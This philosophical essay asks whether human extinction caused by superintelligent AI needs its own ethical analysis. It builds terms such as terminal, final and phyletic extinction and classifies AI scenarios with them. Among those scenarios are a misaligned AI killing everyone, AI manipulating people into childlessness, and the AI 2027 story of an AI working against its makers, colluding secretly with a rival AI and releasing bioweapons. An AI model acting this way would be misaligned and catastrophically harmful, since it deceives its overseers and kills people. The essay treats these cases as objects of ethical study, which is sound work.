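# Human extinction caused by superintelligent AI: does the ethics of extinction need a separate analysis for it?

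## The question and the basic concepts of extinction ethics

Moral philosophers who study the ethics of human extinction ask whether the end of humanity would be good or bad, whether bringing it about would be right or wrong, and why. Émile P. Torres, in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), calls this field existential ethics, where "existential" simply means "having to do with existence". Its standard examples are nuclear war, pandemics and a worldwide refusal to have children, in all of which humanity ends and nothing takes its place. Extinction by artificial intelligence may not fit that pattern, because the system that killed everyone could still exist afterwards.

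Suppose a company builds an AI system about as capable as a human, and the system repeatedly improves its own design until it becomes a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Its aims differ from ours. It kills everyone on Earth within a week and continues to operate, using the planet's matter to pursue those aims. This scenario comes, with small changes, from Torres's *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025).

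Torres gives the imagined system two advantages over people. The first is speed: it processes information millions of times faster than a brain, so human affairs appear almost frozen to it. Torres writes that a hand reaching for the plug would take centuries from the system's point of view. This overstates the effect, since three seconds at a millionfold speed-up come to about five weeks, but weeks would be enough time to plan. The second advantage is access to concepts that human brains cannot form, much as a dog cannot form the concept of a stock market.

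Value misalignment means that the goals a system pursues differ from the ones its makers meant to give it, or from what people value more broadly. The argument that misalignment could be lethal rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that very different final goals imply the same few intermediate ones. A system with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of making steel both do better if they keep running and acquire resources. Killing people could serve either system's goal, without any malice, because people might switch it off and their bodies consist of atoms it could use.

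What would be bad about human extinction caused by a superintelligent AI, apart from the deaths? A pandemic could kill the same eight billion people in the same week and with the same pain, but the aftermath would differ. The pandemic would leave an Earth with plants and animals but nobody who reasons about anything, while the AI would leave an Earth with a superintelligence on it. Someone might find the second outcome less bad if the machine is conscious and its existence is worth having. Someone else might find it worse, for example because the machine strips the planet of its remaining life. A third person might see no moral difference because they think the badness lay entirely in the killing.

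Informed people take the danger seriously. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, 2026). According to Maxwell (2026), his estimate covers the next ten years, and he considers current risks low. Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on the "real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Such a loss of control need not end in extinction.

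Torres is "quite skeptical" of the scenario and uses it only to ask what would follow if it came true. Probability is not the subject here either, because how bad an outcome would be does not depend on how likely it is. Murilo Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, a direct reply to Torres, objects that a vivid threat such as superintelligence can draw worry away from threats with better evidence. That may well be right about where attention should go, but it does not settle what would follow if the scenario came true. It is harder to set aside Vilaça's remark that people can imagine many different superintelligences, and that a verdict on one need not apply to another.

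### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

Torres distinguishes two senses of "extinction". Going Extinct is the process or event by which humanity dies out, and Being Extinct is the lasting condition afterwards of there being no humanity. Torres models this distinction on the one between dying and being dead. Someone may dread the pain of dying but be indifferent to no longer existing, while someone else may dread not existing even if promised a painless death.

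The same split occurs over human extinction. Torres imagines asking two people whether it would be bad if a pandemic caused our extinction. Both say yes. One is thinking only of the suffering and the eight billion shortened lives. The other counts these too, but thinks the absence of everyone who would have lived later is far worse. Their disagreement shows only when someone asks for their reasons or has money to allocate. Anyone who considers Being Extinct a great evil has reason to shift effort from ordinary disasters to those that could kill everybody. Torres does not consider it one, and in the AMA Journal of Ethics' *Author Interview* rejects giving extinction strong priority over poverty, climate change or factory farming.

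The parallel with death is limited, because a person who dies leaves others to miss them, while extinction leaves no human beings. Some philosophers infer that Being Extinct harms nobody and therefore cannot be bad. The parallel is weaker still when a superintelligent AI causes the extinction, because the AI remains, and if it is conscious, so does a subject of experience, though not a human one. Whether the aftermath counts as Being Extinct depends on what "humanity" means. It does count if the word means the species *Homo sapiens*. Some philosophers also include successors (beings or systems that take humanity's place), provided they meet some condition, and on this usage humanity could survive the killing of every human being.

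Nearly everyone can accept what Torres calls the consensus view, that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused human suffering or involuntary early death. Three families of views differ on whether anything else about extinction is bad. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that Going Extinct is. On further-loss views, Being Extinct is bad too. On pro-extinctionist views, Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, although most pro-extinctionists condemn killing as a way of bringing extinction about.

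Vilaça contests both the label "consensus" and the list. Torres cites no evidence of a consensus, and called the same view the "default view" in an earlier book, explaining the change only as a preference for the new term. The complaint about the label is fair. The view itself is modest enough that few would deny it, and Torres names the exception, fringe groups such as the Gaia Liberation Front, which calls for exterminating humanity for the sake of the biosphere.

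Vilaça also finds no stated criterion for treating these three positions as the main ones, but the way Torres compares them supplies one. Suppose a catastrophe kills everyone over a week. All three camps, apart from fringe groups, agree that the situation gets worse with each death. They disagree about whether, once the last person dies, the badness stays level (equivalence), jumps (further loss) or eases (pro-extinction), which are the only three directions it could take. The scheme leaves out philosophers who think that an inhabited and an uninhabited world cannot be compared, and those who think the answer depends on what comes next. That last view is an odd one to take about a pandemic but a rather natural one about a superintelligence.

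### Good and bad, right and wrong

The concepts so far are evaluative, meaning that they concern how good or bad an outcome is. Deontic questions concern what people may, must or must not do. An asteroid that killed everyone would be bad on the consensus view, but nobody would have acted wrongly. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns touches on this difference in passing in *'Humanity'*, when she says that most people may simply find extinction obviously bad, or wrong "depending on its cause".

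Some moral theories give a deontic answer without first ranking outcomes. Contractualism holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, so a contractualist considers what people could object to and doesn't have to work out how bad an empty world would be. Finneron-Burns took this approach in a 2017 article whose abstract appears in the blog post *Extinction* (2023). Finneron-Burns accepts two of four reasons why extinction might be wrong: the pain or death of existing people and the psychological trauma. The two rejected reasons are the prevention of future births and the loss of civilization.

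In the opening scenario, it is not obvious whom the deontic question is about. If the superintelligence is a moral agent, one can ask whether it acted wrongly. If it is not, the question is about the engineers who built it, the executives who decided to go ahead and perhaps the officials who let them. Torres concentrates on the evaluative side "for the sake of simplicity". That is reasonable, but it sets aside the plainest difference between a superintelligence and an asteroid, which is that somebody made the superintelligence. A superintelligence shares this feature with an engineered pathogen that starts a pandemic.

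### Where the field comes from

For most of Western history, people thought human extinction was impossible, which is why, according to Torres, the field is young. One of two beliefs behind this view was the Great Chain of Being, the idea that the world was a complete hierarchy in which no link could be missing, because a gap would have detracted from God's perfection. The other was the Christian expectation that the world would end in eternal life for believers, which ruled out humanity simply disappearing. Georges Cuvier and other naturalists discredited the Great Chain in the early 1800s, and Christianity lost influence among educated people later in the century.

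Kellis (2025), in *Existential Health Care Ethics*, continues this history. Scientists inferred from the second law of thermodynamics that the sun and eventually the universe would run down, ending humanity. The German pessimist Philipp Mainländer welcomed that prospect as an end to suffering. After the Second World War, concern shifted to threats from human activity, such as nuclear weapons and environmental damage. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risks as those that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition refers to intelligent life rather than to humans specifically. AI therefore poses a difficulty for the field, because a superintelligence would also be intelligent and come from Earth. If it survived human extinction, the definition might not count that extinction as an existential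 catastrophe.

Much of the later discussion came from longtermists, who give overwhelming weight to the far future, and from transhumanists, who hope technology will turn humans into something beyond human. Torres dates systematic work on other positions to about 2015. The second part of Torres's *Human Extinction* (2024) is titled "Existential Ethics". In 2025 Torres applied that framework to superintelligence, saying that philosophers lacked a robust framework for the question.

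Vilaça doubts Torres's claim that the ethics of extinction lacked a good framework, and reports 259 and 174 Google Scholar results for two searches that combine "artificial superintelligence" with "theoretical framework". Neither search included the word "extinction", so the results are weak evidence against that claim. Finneron-Burns also describes the ethics of extinction as largely neglected until quite recently. But a neglected topic can still have a good framework, and Torres's article does not review enough of the literature to show that this one had none.

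### What "distinct analysis" could mean

Torres's 2025 article applies concepts made for extinction in general to one cause. This works if the concepts fit. Saying that extinction by superintelligence requires distinct analysis implies that in some way they do not. But people could mean quite different things by this, and each of these claims needs its own kind of support.

The claim that extinction by superintelligent AI needs a separate analysis could mean that it calls for new categories of extinction. Torres (Salon, 2023) already distinguished at least six types of human extinction, partly by whether humanity leaves successors. To show that this list is inadequate, one would have to describe an extinction caused by superintelligence that fits none of these types, or that fits two types that should be mutually exclusive.

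A more ambitious claim is that superintelligence introduces sources of value or wrongness that no other cause of extinction does. Two candidates are the wellbeing of the surviving machine and the wrong that people commit by building what kills everyone. New categories would not be enough to establish this claim, because a new name for a way of going extinct need not make the extinction any better or worse. The source of value or wrongness must also be new in kind. For someone who already counts every happy life, human or not, a happy machine adds more of a familiar value. A laboratory that released a lethal pathogen it had created would also have made what killed everyone, so the wrong of building it may not be new.

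The most modest claim is that applying existing moral principles to extinction caused by superintelligent AI can lead to different verdicts than applying them to extinction from other causes. For example, a utilitarian who counts all wellbeing, whoever has it, would judge an Earth run by flourishing machines very differently from an Earth empty of minds, using the same principle for both. If the claim is only this, the AI case needs careful analysis and the facts about the machines become morally important, but moral theory does not change.

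Whether extinction caused by superintelligent AI needs a separate analysis depends partly on the view of extinction one already holds. Equivalence theorists think that extinction raises no unique moral problem, because everything bad about it can be described in terms of suffering and death. On their view, a superintelligence could be special only in how it kills, and its survival after humanity makes no moral difference. Finneron-Burns also gives the machine's survival no moral weight, but on the grounds that humanity ends if AI replaces human beings, even AI that can do everything they can, and that the continuation of intelligent life without humans is no better than human extinction. A philosopher who follows Bostrom and counts Earth-originating intelligent life as humanity would call the killing a catastrophe, but would have to determine what sort of thing the machine is before calling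 the result extinction.

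## Terminal, final and phyletic extinction defined

Torres lists at least six kinds of extinction, but there are other ways to sort the cases. Finneron-Burns, for example, sorts senses of "humanity" instead of senses of "extinction". Torres has also changed the meaning of one central term.

Let H(t) be the number of members of *Homo sapiens* alive at time t, and S(t) the number of successors that exist at that time, regardless of their moral worth.

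### Terminal and final extinction

Terminal extinction, as Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, explains it, would occur if our species died out forever. Call the moment of the last human death T. Extinction is terminal if

H(t) = 0 for every t from T onward.

Terminal extinction requires that the human population fall to zero and stay there. Without the requirement of permanence, the result is what Torres calls demographic extinction, in which the population dwindles to zero but might return. If everyone died and an automated laboratory rebuilt human beings from stored DNA two hundred years later, humanity would have undergone demographic extinction but not terminal extinction. Torres's minimal definition in the article on superintelligence also omits permanence, since it requires only that humanity existed at one time and did not exist at some later time.

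Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, mentions a possible objection to the word "permanent" in Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which is that a civilization that lay in ruins for billions of years and then recovered would not count as permanently damaged. The same objection applies to the word "forever" in the definition of terminal extinction. If the laboratory took a billion years to start up, the extinction would still not be terminal, although for most purposes people would want to treat it as terminal.

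H(t) is also only a headcount. A species can be doomed well before its population reaches zero, because a very small population lacks the genetic diversity to persist. Torres cites estimates of the minimum viable human population that range from 150 to 40,000 people. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. H(t) is then two, so no extinction of any kind has occurred yet. She doubts that anyone who worries about extinction would find this reassuring, and I see no reason to expect a headcount to reflect that worry.

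Final extinction adds a condition about successors. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* (2025), Torres describes it as disappearing entirely and forever without leaving any successors behind. In the notation,

H(t) = 0 and S(t) = 0 for every t from T onward.

Final extinction entails terminal extinction, because its definition includes the condition on H(t), but the reverse is not true. Torres gives the example of a new species of genetically modified people that arises within one or two generations, after which the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* die out. H(t) is then permanently zero while S(t) is not, so the extinction is terminal but not final.

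T must be the same moment in both conditions. If final extinction required only that both numbers be zero from some time onward, almost every terminal extinction would eventually count as final, since successors presumably die out too. Fixing T at the last human death avoids this, but it has the odd result that an extinction would not be final if the modified people outlived the last ordinary human by a week. Someone who dreads final extinction because it leaves nobody to continue human projects would hardly care about that week. The definition covers only whether there were successors, not how long they lasted or how they fared.

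The arrival of successors does not amount to extinction either. Torres notes that a posthuman species might coexist with "legacy humans", perhaps keeping them as pets or in pens. As long as some of these humans are alive, H(t) is above zero and neither terminal nor final extinction has occurred, however little control they have over their own lives.

### Phyletic extinction

Phyletic extinction, also called pseudoextinction, is a term from biology. A population can change so much over time that biologists would classify its later members as a different species. The earlier species no longer exists, although its line of descent never broke. Recently Extinct Species' *Defining Extinction* describes this as a case where a species has living descendants, but none still shows the traits by which biologists identified it.

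A possible example close to our own ancestry is *Australopithecus anamensis*, an upright-walking ape that lived in East Africa about four million years ago. Many researchers have thought that it gradually turned into *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the skeleton "Lucy". On that account, parents had children who closely resembled them, and after enough generations the population belonged to another species without any die-off. Biologists call such change along a single unbranched line anagenesis.

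The example is disputed. In 2019 the anthropologist Yohannes Haile-Selassie and colleagues described a skull of *anamensis* from Ethiopia and argued that the species had overlapped with *afarensis* for at least 100,000 years. If they are right, only one population of *anamensis* evolved into *afarensis*, while others stayed as they were and later disappeared. Those other populations may have died out in the ordinary sense, leaving no descendants.

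Torres's example of genetically modified people has this branching shape, since some humans give rise to the new species and "the remaining members" die out beside it. In a purer case from the 2015 essay, Torres imagines that natural selection works on humanity for millions of years, until we have become *Gedanken experimentus*, a wiser, fitter, more intelligent and more altruistic species. No group of ordinary humans remains to die out. In the article on health care ethics, Torres also lists the use of biomedical technology to re-engineer our species into "one or more" posthuman species among the ways humanity could go extinct.

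Whether phyletic extinction is also terminal depends on what it takes for a species to disappear. On one reading, a species disappears when it has no members left. The last *Homo sapiens* would die of old age, survived by grandchildren whom a taxonomist would place in another species. Phyletic extinction would then be terminal, provided that H(t) stayed at zero because nobody brought the old species back. On the other reading, a species disappears only if its population dies out, ending the line of descent. The case of *Gedanken experimentus* would then not be terminal extinction, because the line of descent would continue.

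Torres's wording allows both readings. "Disappears entirely and forever" suggests that only the absence of members matters, while "die out" suggests the end of a population. Torres also says we would disappear "just like the dinosaurs and dodo before us", but this does not show which reading is meant, because the dodo left no descendants, whereas one group of dinosaurs gave rise to the birds.

The first reading seems better to me. It matches the formula H(t) = 0 and the biological usage that Finneron-Burns reports, in which a species is extinct once its last individual has died. It also explains why Torres can list re-engineering as a way to go extinct. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Human extinction* (2022) defines human extinction as "the destruction of all members of the species Homo sapiens", which would exclude gradual change but also a worldwide refusal to have children, one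 of the field's standard cases.

If phyletic extinction is terminal, however, then ordinary evolution would eventually make us terminally extinct without harming anyone. Torres called this the Problem of Good Extinction in 2015. If we define an existential risk as a threat of human extinction, our slow evolution into *Gedanken experimentus* counts as a catastrophe, though most people would welcome it. Anyone who thinks terminal extinction is always bad has to accept that this outcome is bad in at least one respect, or explain why it is an exception.

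The notation also cannot distinguish phyletic extinction from replacement by a rival species. Suppose that over two centuries H(t) falls from eight billion to zero while S(t) rises from zero to eight billion. These curves fit a population whose children are less like *Homo sapiens* with each generation, but they fit equally well a population that a rival species crowds out or kills. Terminal and final extinction depend only on the numbers, whereas phyletic extinction requires that H(t) reach zero *because* the descendants of *Homo sapiens* have become something else. A machine that replaced us would therefore not bring about phyletic extinction merely by existing afterwards.

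When one species gradually evolves into another, no generation contains a clear last member, so T has no exact value. Recently Extinct Species calls the boundary "largely arbitrary", since taxonomists have to decide how many identifying traits a population may lose before it counts as a new species. We can still identify clear cases, just as we can tell that a forty-year-old is an adult even though we can't name the day they became one. H(t) is clearly positive today and would clearly be zero once *Gedanken experimentus* was established, even if nobody could date the change.

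Phyletic and final extinction exclude each other only if our descendants count as successors. At T, when the last *Homo sapiens* has died, the descendants are alive, so S(T) is above zero. If we excluded them on the grounds that they are simply us, a few thousand generations later, and so have not taken our place, S(T) and H(T) would both be zero, and the extinction would count as final even though billions of our descendants were alive. The definitions work only if successors can include beings that continue humanity as well as beings that replace it.

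### Normative and premature extinction

Two of Torres's six kinds require a value judgment. Normative extinction would occur if humanity had successors that lacked some attribute they ought to have, such as consciousness. Premature extinction would occur if humanity went extinct before reaching some goal that matters, such as a complete scientific understanding of the universe. Two people could agree about H(t) and S(t) at every moment and still disagree about whether an extinction was normative, because they disagree about what successors ought to be like.

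Normative extinction, on this definition, requires successors, so it cannot also be final. Mantella's *La dictadura del futuro*, a Spanish-language article from 2026 that draws on Torres's book, drops this requirement and treats normative extinction as the loss of one or more properties that we consider morally relevant. *Homo sapiens* could survive such a loss. Mantella's example is the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*, in which the species lives on but what we value as "humanity" does not. In a similar case from Finneron-Burns, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. Art, science and complex language end, though H(t) need not fall. Torres's 2023 definition would not count this as normative extinction, because nothing has succeeded us.

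Mantella also uses "phyletic" more broadly, for any end of the species. In one of the article's examples, we all die and leave behind an artificial intelligence as a "spiritual heir". Under Torres's definition, this is terminal but not phyletic extinction, because *Homo sapiens* has not changed into anything else. In this literature, "phyletic extinction" can therefore mean either the transformation of a species or any way in which it might end.

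### How "terminal" has changed its meaning

Torres has not always separated terminal from final extinction in the way described above. In a 2021 comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, which invited philosophers to complete a survey of roughly fifty questions, Torres explained that most of the survey assumed "terminal extinction". This meant that the population dwindles to zero, that this remains the case forever, and that "we leave no successors". The last condition gave the term the meaning Torres now gives to final extinction. By 2023 Torres had moved that condition to final extinction, and still placed it there in 2025.

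In the 2015 essay, Torres remarks that, going by the dictionary, one would expect "terminal" to mean "an end to our lineage". A lineage does not end when it turns into a new species, so this sense, like the one in the comment, is closer to final extinction than to the later meaning of "terminal".

The change in meaning matters when comparing texts from different years. A philosopher who said in the 2021 survey that terminal extinction would be bad was judging a world with no successors. That answer is not evidence of what philosophers think about being replaced, a possibility that "terminal extinction" now leaves open.

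Torres has also described everyday usage in two ways. In 2023 they wrote that for most of us "human extinction" means terminal extinction, but in an essay for Aeon the same year they called final extinction the "prototypical conception". Both descriptions may be accurate, if incomplete. When people picture an asteroid or a pandemic, they imagine the species vanishing without successors, so they don't have to decide whether the lack of successors is part of what they mean.

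Bostrom uses "terminal" in yet another sense, to describe a degree of severity. He classifies risks by how widely a harm spreads and how severe it is. As Torres reports in the 2015 essay, a terminal harm for Bostrom is one "causing death or permanently and drastically reducing quality of life". An outcome can therefore be terminal in his sense even if humanity survives, for example if everyone's descendants lived in misery under a regime that never fell.

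Aging is terminal in Bostrom's sense because it kills everyone who lives long enough, and it affects people everywhere. But it does not make humanity terminally extinct in Torres's sense, because new people are born. A worldwide decision to have no children would be terminal in Torres's sense but not in Bostrom's, because it would bring H(t) to zero permanently but need not cause any additional deaths.

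### What counts as a successor

Final extinction differs from terminal extinction only in S(t), which nobody can work out without knowing what a successor is. Torres defines the term in the 2023 article: "A successor is anything that succeeds or comes after us". Taken literally, this is far too broad. The 2015 essay mentions a volcanic winter that lasts for decades and kills every human but spares the chimpanzees. The chimpanzees would come after us, as would the beetles and the bacteria. Final extinction would then require the death of everything on Earth, so a pandemic that killed only people would not qualify.

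Torres presumably means something narrower, and elsewhere in the same article speaks of successors that "take our place". But suppose chimpanzees spread into the empty cities, and after some millions of years their descendants built cities of their own. They would have taken our place if a successor only has to fill the role that humanity once filled, but not if it has to come from us, by birth or by manufacture. The second test would count cattle and wheat as successors because people bred them, but a field of wheat growing wild after the last farmer's death is not a successor in any sense that Torres needs.

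Another option is to require that successors have some moral worth. In 2015 Torres tentatively proposed something similar for existential risk, defining the group at stake as our current population "or any future population that we care about". This would exclude the wheat and perhaps the beetles, but it would undermine the rest of the classification. Normative extinction is supposed to occur when successors exist but lack something important. If a being had to have everything important to count as a successor, every normative extinction would become a final one. The scheme therefore needs a definition of "successor" that doesn't depend on moral worth but is still narrow enough to exclude the beetles.

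Torres's later wording does not supply one. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025) describes final extinction as our species dying out "without being replaced by posthumans". This differs from leaving no successors, unless every successor is a posthuman. In *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres comes close to equating successors with posthumans, giving genetically modified humanoids and superintelligent AIs as examples of successors and adding that people often call these "posthumans". But if something we made outlives us and takes over the planet without being a posthuman, the two wordings give different results. The extinction is not final under the 2023 definition, because we have a successor, but it is final under the late 2025 wording, because no posthuman has replaced us.

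## Which kind of extinction a superintelligence would cause

A superintelligence could cause different kinds of extinction, depending on how it ended humanity, and some outcomes that people fear are not extinction. The table classifies seven cases. Humanity here means only *Homo sapiens*. The classification follows Torres's later definitions, on which extinction is terminal if the species is gone forever, and final if the species also leaves no successors. Anything that takes humanity's place counts as a successor, whatever its moral worth.

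| Case | Terminal? | Final? | Phyletic? | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI kills everyone, then ceases to operate | Yes | Yes, if it stops soon enough | No | An AI that ran on for years might count as a successor |
| 2. It kills everyone and persists without consciousness | Yes | No | No | Also normative, if successors ought to be conscious |
| 3. It kills everyone and persists as a society of conscious minds | Yes | No | No | Normative only if the minds lack something else that matters |
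| 4. It persuades everyone to stop having children | Yes | Only if the AI ends too | No | Nobody dies early |
| 5. People merge with machines or upload their minds over generations | Yes, once no *Homo sapiens* is left | No | Possibly | Depends on whether people change or copies replace them |
| 6. It kills everyone but later recreates humans from stored data | No | No | No | Demographic extinction |
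| 7. It leaves a small captive population | No | No | No | Not extinction while anyone is alive |

### Killing everyone: cases 1 to 3

Cases 1, 2 and 3 could look the same on the day the last human dies. Suppose that the same unconscious AI system kills everyone with the same pathogen in three possible worlds. In one world, the AI has completed its only task and switches itself off that night. In another, it runs mines and factories for a million years without ever becoming conscious. In the third, it starts building conscious machines fifty years later, and these form a society with friendships, quarrels and literature.

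Nobody who inspected the Earth on that Tuesday could tell which kind of extinction had occurred, because that depends on the whole future after the last death. This is true of any extinction, but a superintelligence that killed everyone would be an obvious candidate for a successor, which an ordinary pandemic would not leave. What the superintelligence did next would determine which kind of extinction it had caused.

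Case 1 is final extinction, but the formula gives that result only if the AI does not count as a successor. The AI is still running when the last person dies, so if it counts, S(T) is one and the extinction is not final. It is sensible not to count it, because a machine that switches itself off the same night has not taken anybody's place. But then whether something is a successor when the last person dies depends on what it does afterwards, and although an hour is too short and a million years is plenty, there is no precise point at which it has run for long enough.

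After human extinction, an AI might stop operating because it had no reason to continue, or because it still needed people to replace worn-out chips and to fuel and repair power stations. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) quotes a forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch in which humanity dies out after machines have automated enough industries to "fully sustain a non-human economy". A system that killed everyone before that point would probably fail soon afterwards. AI might also destroy humanity without taking over. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption by AI, without any AI gaining control. If malfunctioning systems wrecked the world's food supply and then broke down for lack of maintenance, AI would have caused an extinction that left no successor.

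In cases 2 and 3 the AI remains, so the extinction is terminal but not final. Case 2 is also normative extinction if successors ought to be conscious. Bostrom calls such a future, in which a civilization keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared, a "Disneyland with no children". Case 3 is normative extinction only if the machines lack something else that successors ought to have, such as a sense of right and wrong. In the Tuesday example, though, case 3 begins with fifty years in which the only successor is unconscious. Torres's definition does not specify when successors must have the required attribute, so one could say that normative extinction ended after fifty years, or that it never happened.

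These verdicts depend on the definitions. If only posthumans count as successors, as in Torres's late 2025 wording, case 2 is a final extinction unless an unconscious machine can be a posthuman. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. If the machines in case 3 met that condition, human extinction would not have occurred by their definition. Torres adds that one could still call the killing a horrible catastrophe, but that it would be "more like genocide than omnicide" (the murder of everyone).

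None of these three cases is phyletic extinction, because no human population turns into the AI. The AI already existed alongside the people it killed. A simple test is whether the last humans have living descendants, and the last victims of the pathogen have none.

A superintelligence could be called a cultural descendant of humanity, because developers train language models on human writing and it might carry over human languages, knowledge and perhaps some values. But if it caused our extinction, the case would at most resemble one in which a new species branches off and then exterminates its parent species. The parent population dies without changing into anything else, just as it would if the killer were unrelated to it.

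### Childlessness and uploading: cases 4 and 5

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that fully respects human interests and surpasses people in moral reasoning. It finds that biological creatures almost never achieve even a neutral balance of good and bad experiences. People fail to notice this because evolution gave them an "existence bias", a tendency to do almost anything to keep existing. The superintelligence also finds that people's own values imply that preventing suffering matters more than adding happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that future conscious beings on Earth would be better off never existing.

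The name refers to anti-natalism, a philosophical tradition that assigns a negative value to coming into existence. Anti-natalists generally reject killing and ask people not to have children. Metzinger stresses that the scenario is not a prediction, and it ends before the superintelligence acts. He does not expect people to agree with the superintelligence, since he thinks humanity would immediately declare war on such a system.

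The peaceful ending of case 4 is closer to a variant by Torres, in which an AI highly skilled at social manipulation convinces everyone that procreation is wrong, and the species dies out over 120 years. As Torres notes, the AI would not have to convince everyone, since the population would still shrink to zero if births stayed permanently below replacement level.

This extinction is terminal but not phyletic, since the last people die without descendants. Whether it is final depends on what the AI does next. Metzinger writes that a fully rational superintelligence would have no problem with ending its own existence if it saw good reasons to. A system that suffered might therefore shut itself down once the last person had died. But Metzinger also wonders whether the system might already have solved the problem of suffering for itself, which would remove that reason to stop. It might even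 have a reason to continue, since wild animals would still be suffering. In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, however, Gloor describes the system as an AI built to help people with ethical deliberation, a job that would end when nobody was left to advise.

Metzinger also sketches an alternative in which nobody would need to die out, because the AI helps people change the architecture of their brains so that their lives become worth living. But if the changes went far enough, the result would be a version of case 5, in which people merge with machines or upload their minds (copy the structure of their brains into a computer and run it there).

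Merging is the better candidate for phyletic extinction. If each generation had a few more artificial parts and genetic changes than its parents, the last undoubted members of *Homo sapiens* would have living grandchildren who no longer belonged to the species. Artificial parts alone would hardly be enough, because a woman with a pacemaker is still human and so are her children.

Uploading is harder to classify. If an upload is the same person as the human it came from, then human beings have turned into machines, and the extinction is phyletic in an extended sense, since biologists apply the term to populations that reproduce and uploads are not offspring. If the upload is only a copy, the original person eventually dies and the copy is a successor. Case 5 would then end much like case 3, except that people chose it. The classification therefore depends on a theory of personal identity,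 which biologists do not need to classify extinct apes.

Only a few people might have uploads that lasted. The economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy of uploads. As Kulveit and colleagues summarize it, competition leaves mostly short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Even if uploads continue the people they came from, only those few would have changed into something new, and everyone else would have died out in the ordinary way. *Homo sapiens* would not be extinct as long as one village refused to upload and went on having children.

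### Recreated and captive humans: cases 6 and 7

Case 6 is only demographic extinction, because the population returns. If the AI instead stores human genomes for as long as it exists and never grows anyone from them, the extinction is terminal, even though the AI could have reversed it at any time.

What the AI makes from the data also matters. Growing people from stored genomes would restore the species and raise H(t) above zero, but they would not be the people who died. Running stored brain scans as software might bring back billions of the people who died, if uploads are the same people, but H(t) would stay at zero because there would be no living members of *Homo sapiens*.

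Case 7 is not extinction, because somebody is still alive. Under the glossary entry *Extinction* from IPBES, the intergovernmental biodiversity body, a species is "functionally extinct" if its numbers are so low that it no longer has functional importance. A few hundred people in an enclosure would fit that description. In Truthdig, Torres compares humans in this position to gorillas in a zoo. Such a small group might lack the genetic diversity to survive by itself, but its keeper could manage its breeding, so people might last longer in captivity than in freedom. If the keeper stopped feeding them, the case would become one of the others.

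### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a detailed story of how superintelligence might arrive, with two alternative endings. The title is the year in which they then thought artificial general intelligence was most likely to arrive, although their median estimates were somewhat later, as they explain in a note they later added to the web version.

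In the "race" ending, a committee overseeing a fictional American company votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, an AI system that shows signs of working against its makers. Agent-4 designs a more capable system to serve its own aims, and this new system secretly reaches a compromise with a Chinese rival. The two systems create a joint one, Consensus-1, which waits until a robot economy covers large parts of the planet. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

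Torres considers the story mostly science-fiction speculation and points out that each added detail makes a story less probable, even if it makes it more believable. The details are still useful for classification, because they show how many of the seven cases a single ending can involve.

After the killing, the robots spread through the solar system, so the extinction is not final. Deciding between case 2 and case 3 requires knowing whether the AIs are conscious, which Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open because they think it doesn't matter to their story. Whether the AIs are conscious doesn't affect who wins, but it may well decide whether the extinction is normative. Kokotajlo and colleagues end the story with "a glorious future" for a civilization that began on Earth but no longer includes human beings. Anyone who, like Bostrom, counts all intelligent life from Earth as humanity would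 have to say that humanity survived.

Robots also scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues add that arguably only a few people "actually died". Five years later, the scans are still in a memory bank with human genomes, and the story ends before we learn what happens to them. If Consensus-1 never uses either, the extinction is terminal. If it grows people from the genomes, the ending becomes case 6. If it runs the scans on a computer, it has uploaded people without asking them.

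By 2035 the Earth also has bioengineered human-like creatures, which are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in office-like environments all day, looking at readouts and excitedly approving of everything, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. If these creatures belong to *Homo sapiens*, H(t) is above zero and the ending is closer to case 6 or 7. The comparison with corgis doesn't settle whether they do, since some taxonomists classify dogs as a subspecies of wolf and others as a separate species. Kokotajlo and colleagues evidently do not consider the creatures human, because they call the stored genomes and scans the "sole surviving artifacts of an earlier era".

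Even if the creatures are a new species, it is doubtful that humanity has gone extinct phyletically. Wolves became corgis through an unbroken series of litters, but the story mentions the creatures only after every human is dead. If Consensus-1 made them from stored DNA, the line of descent was broken. If it bred them from living people before the attack, some humans gave rise to a new species while the rest died out. That would resemble the branching form of phyletic extinction, except that the rest were massacred rather than dwindling away. The creatures are also odd successors, since the machines run everything and the only human role the creatures have taken over is approving the AI's work.

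### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep relying on humans will lose out to those that do not. The incentive to meet human needs then steadily weakens. No AI attacks anyone in this scenario, and it could happen even if every individual AI did what its users asked, and without a sudden jump to superintelligence.

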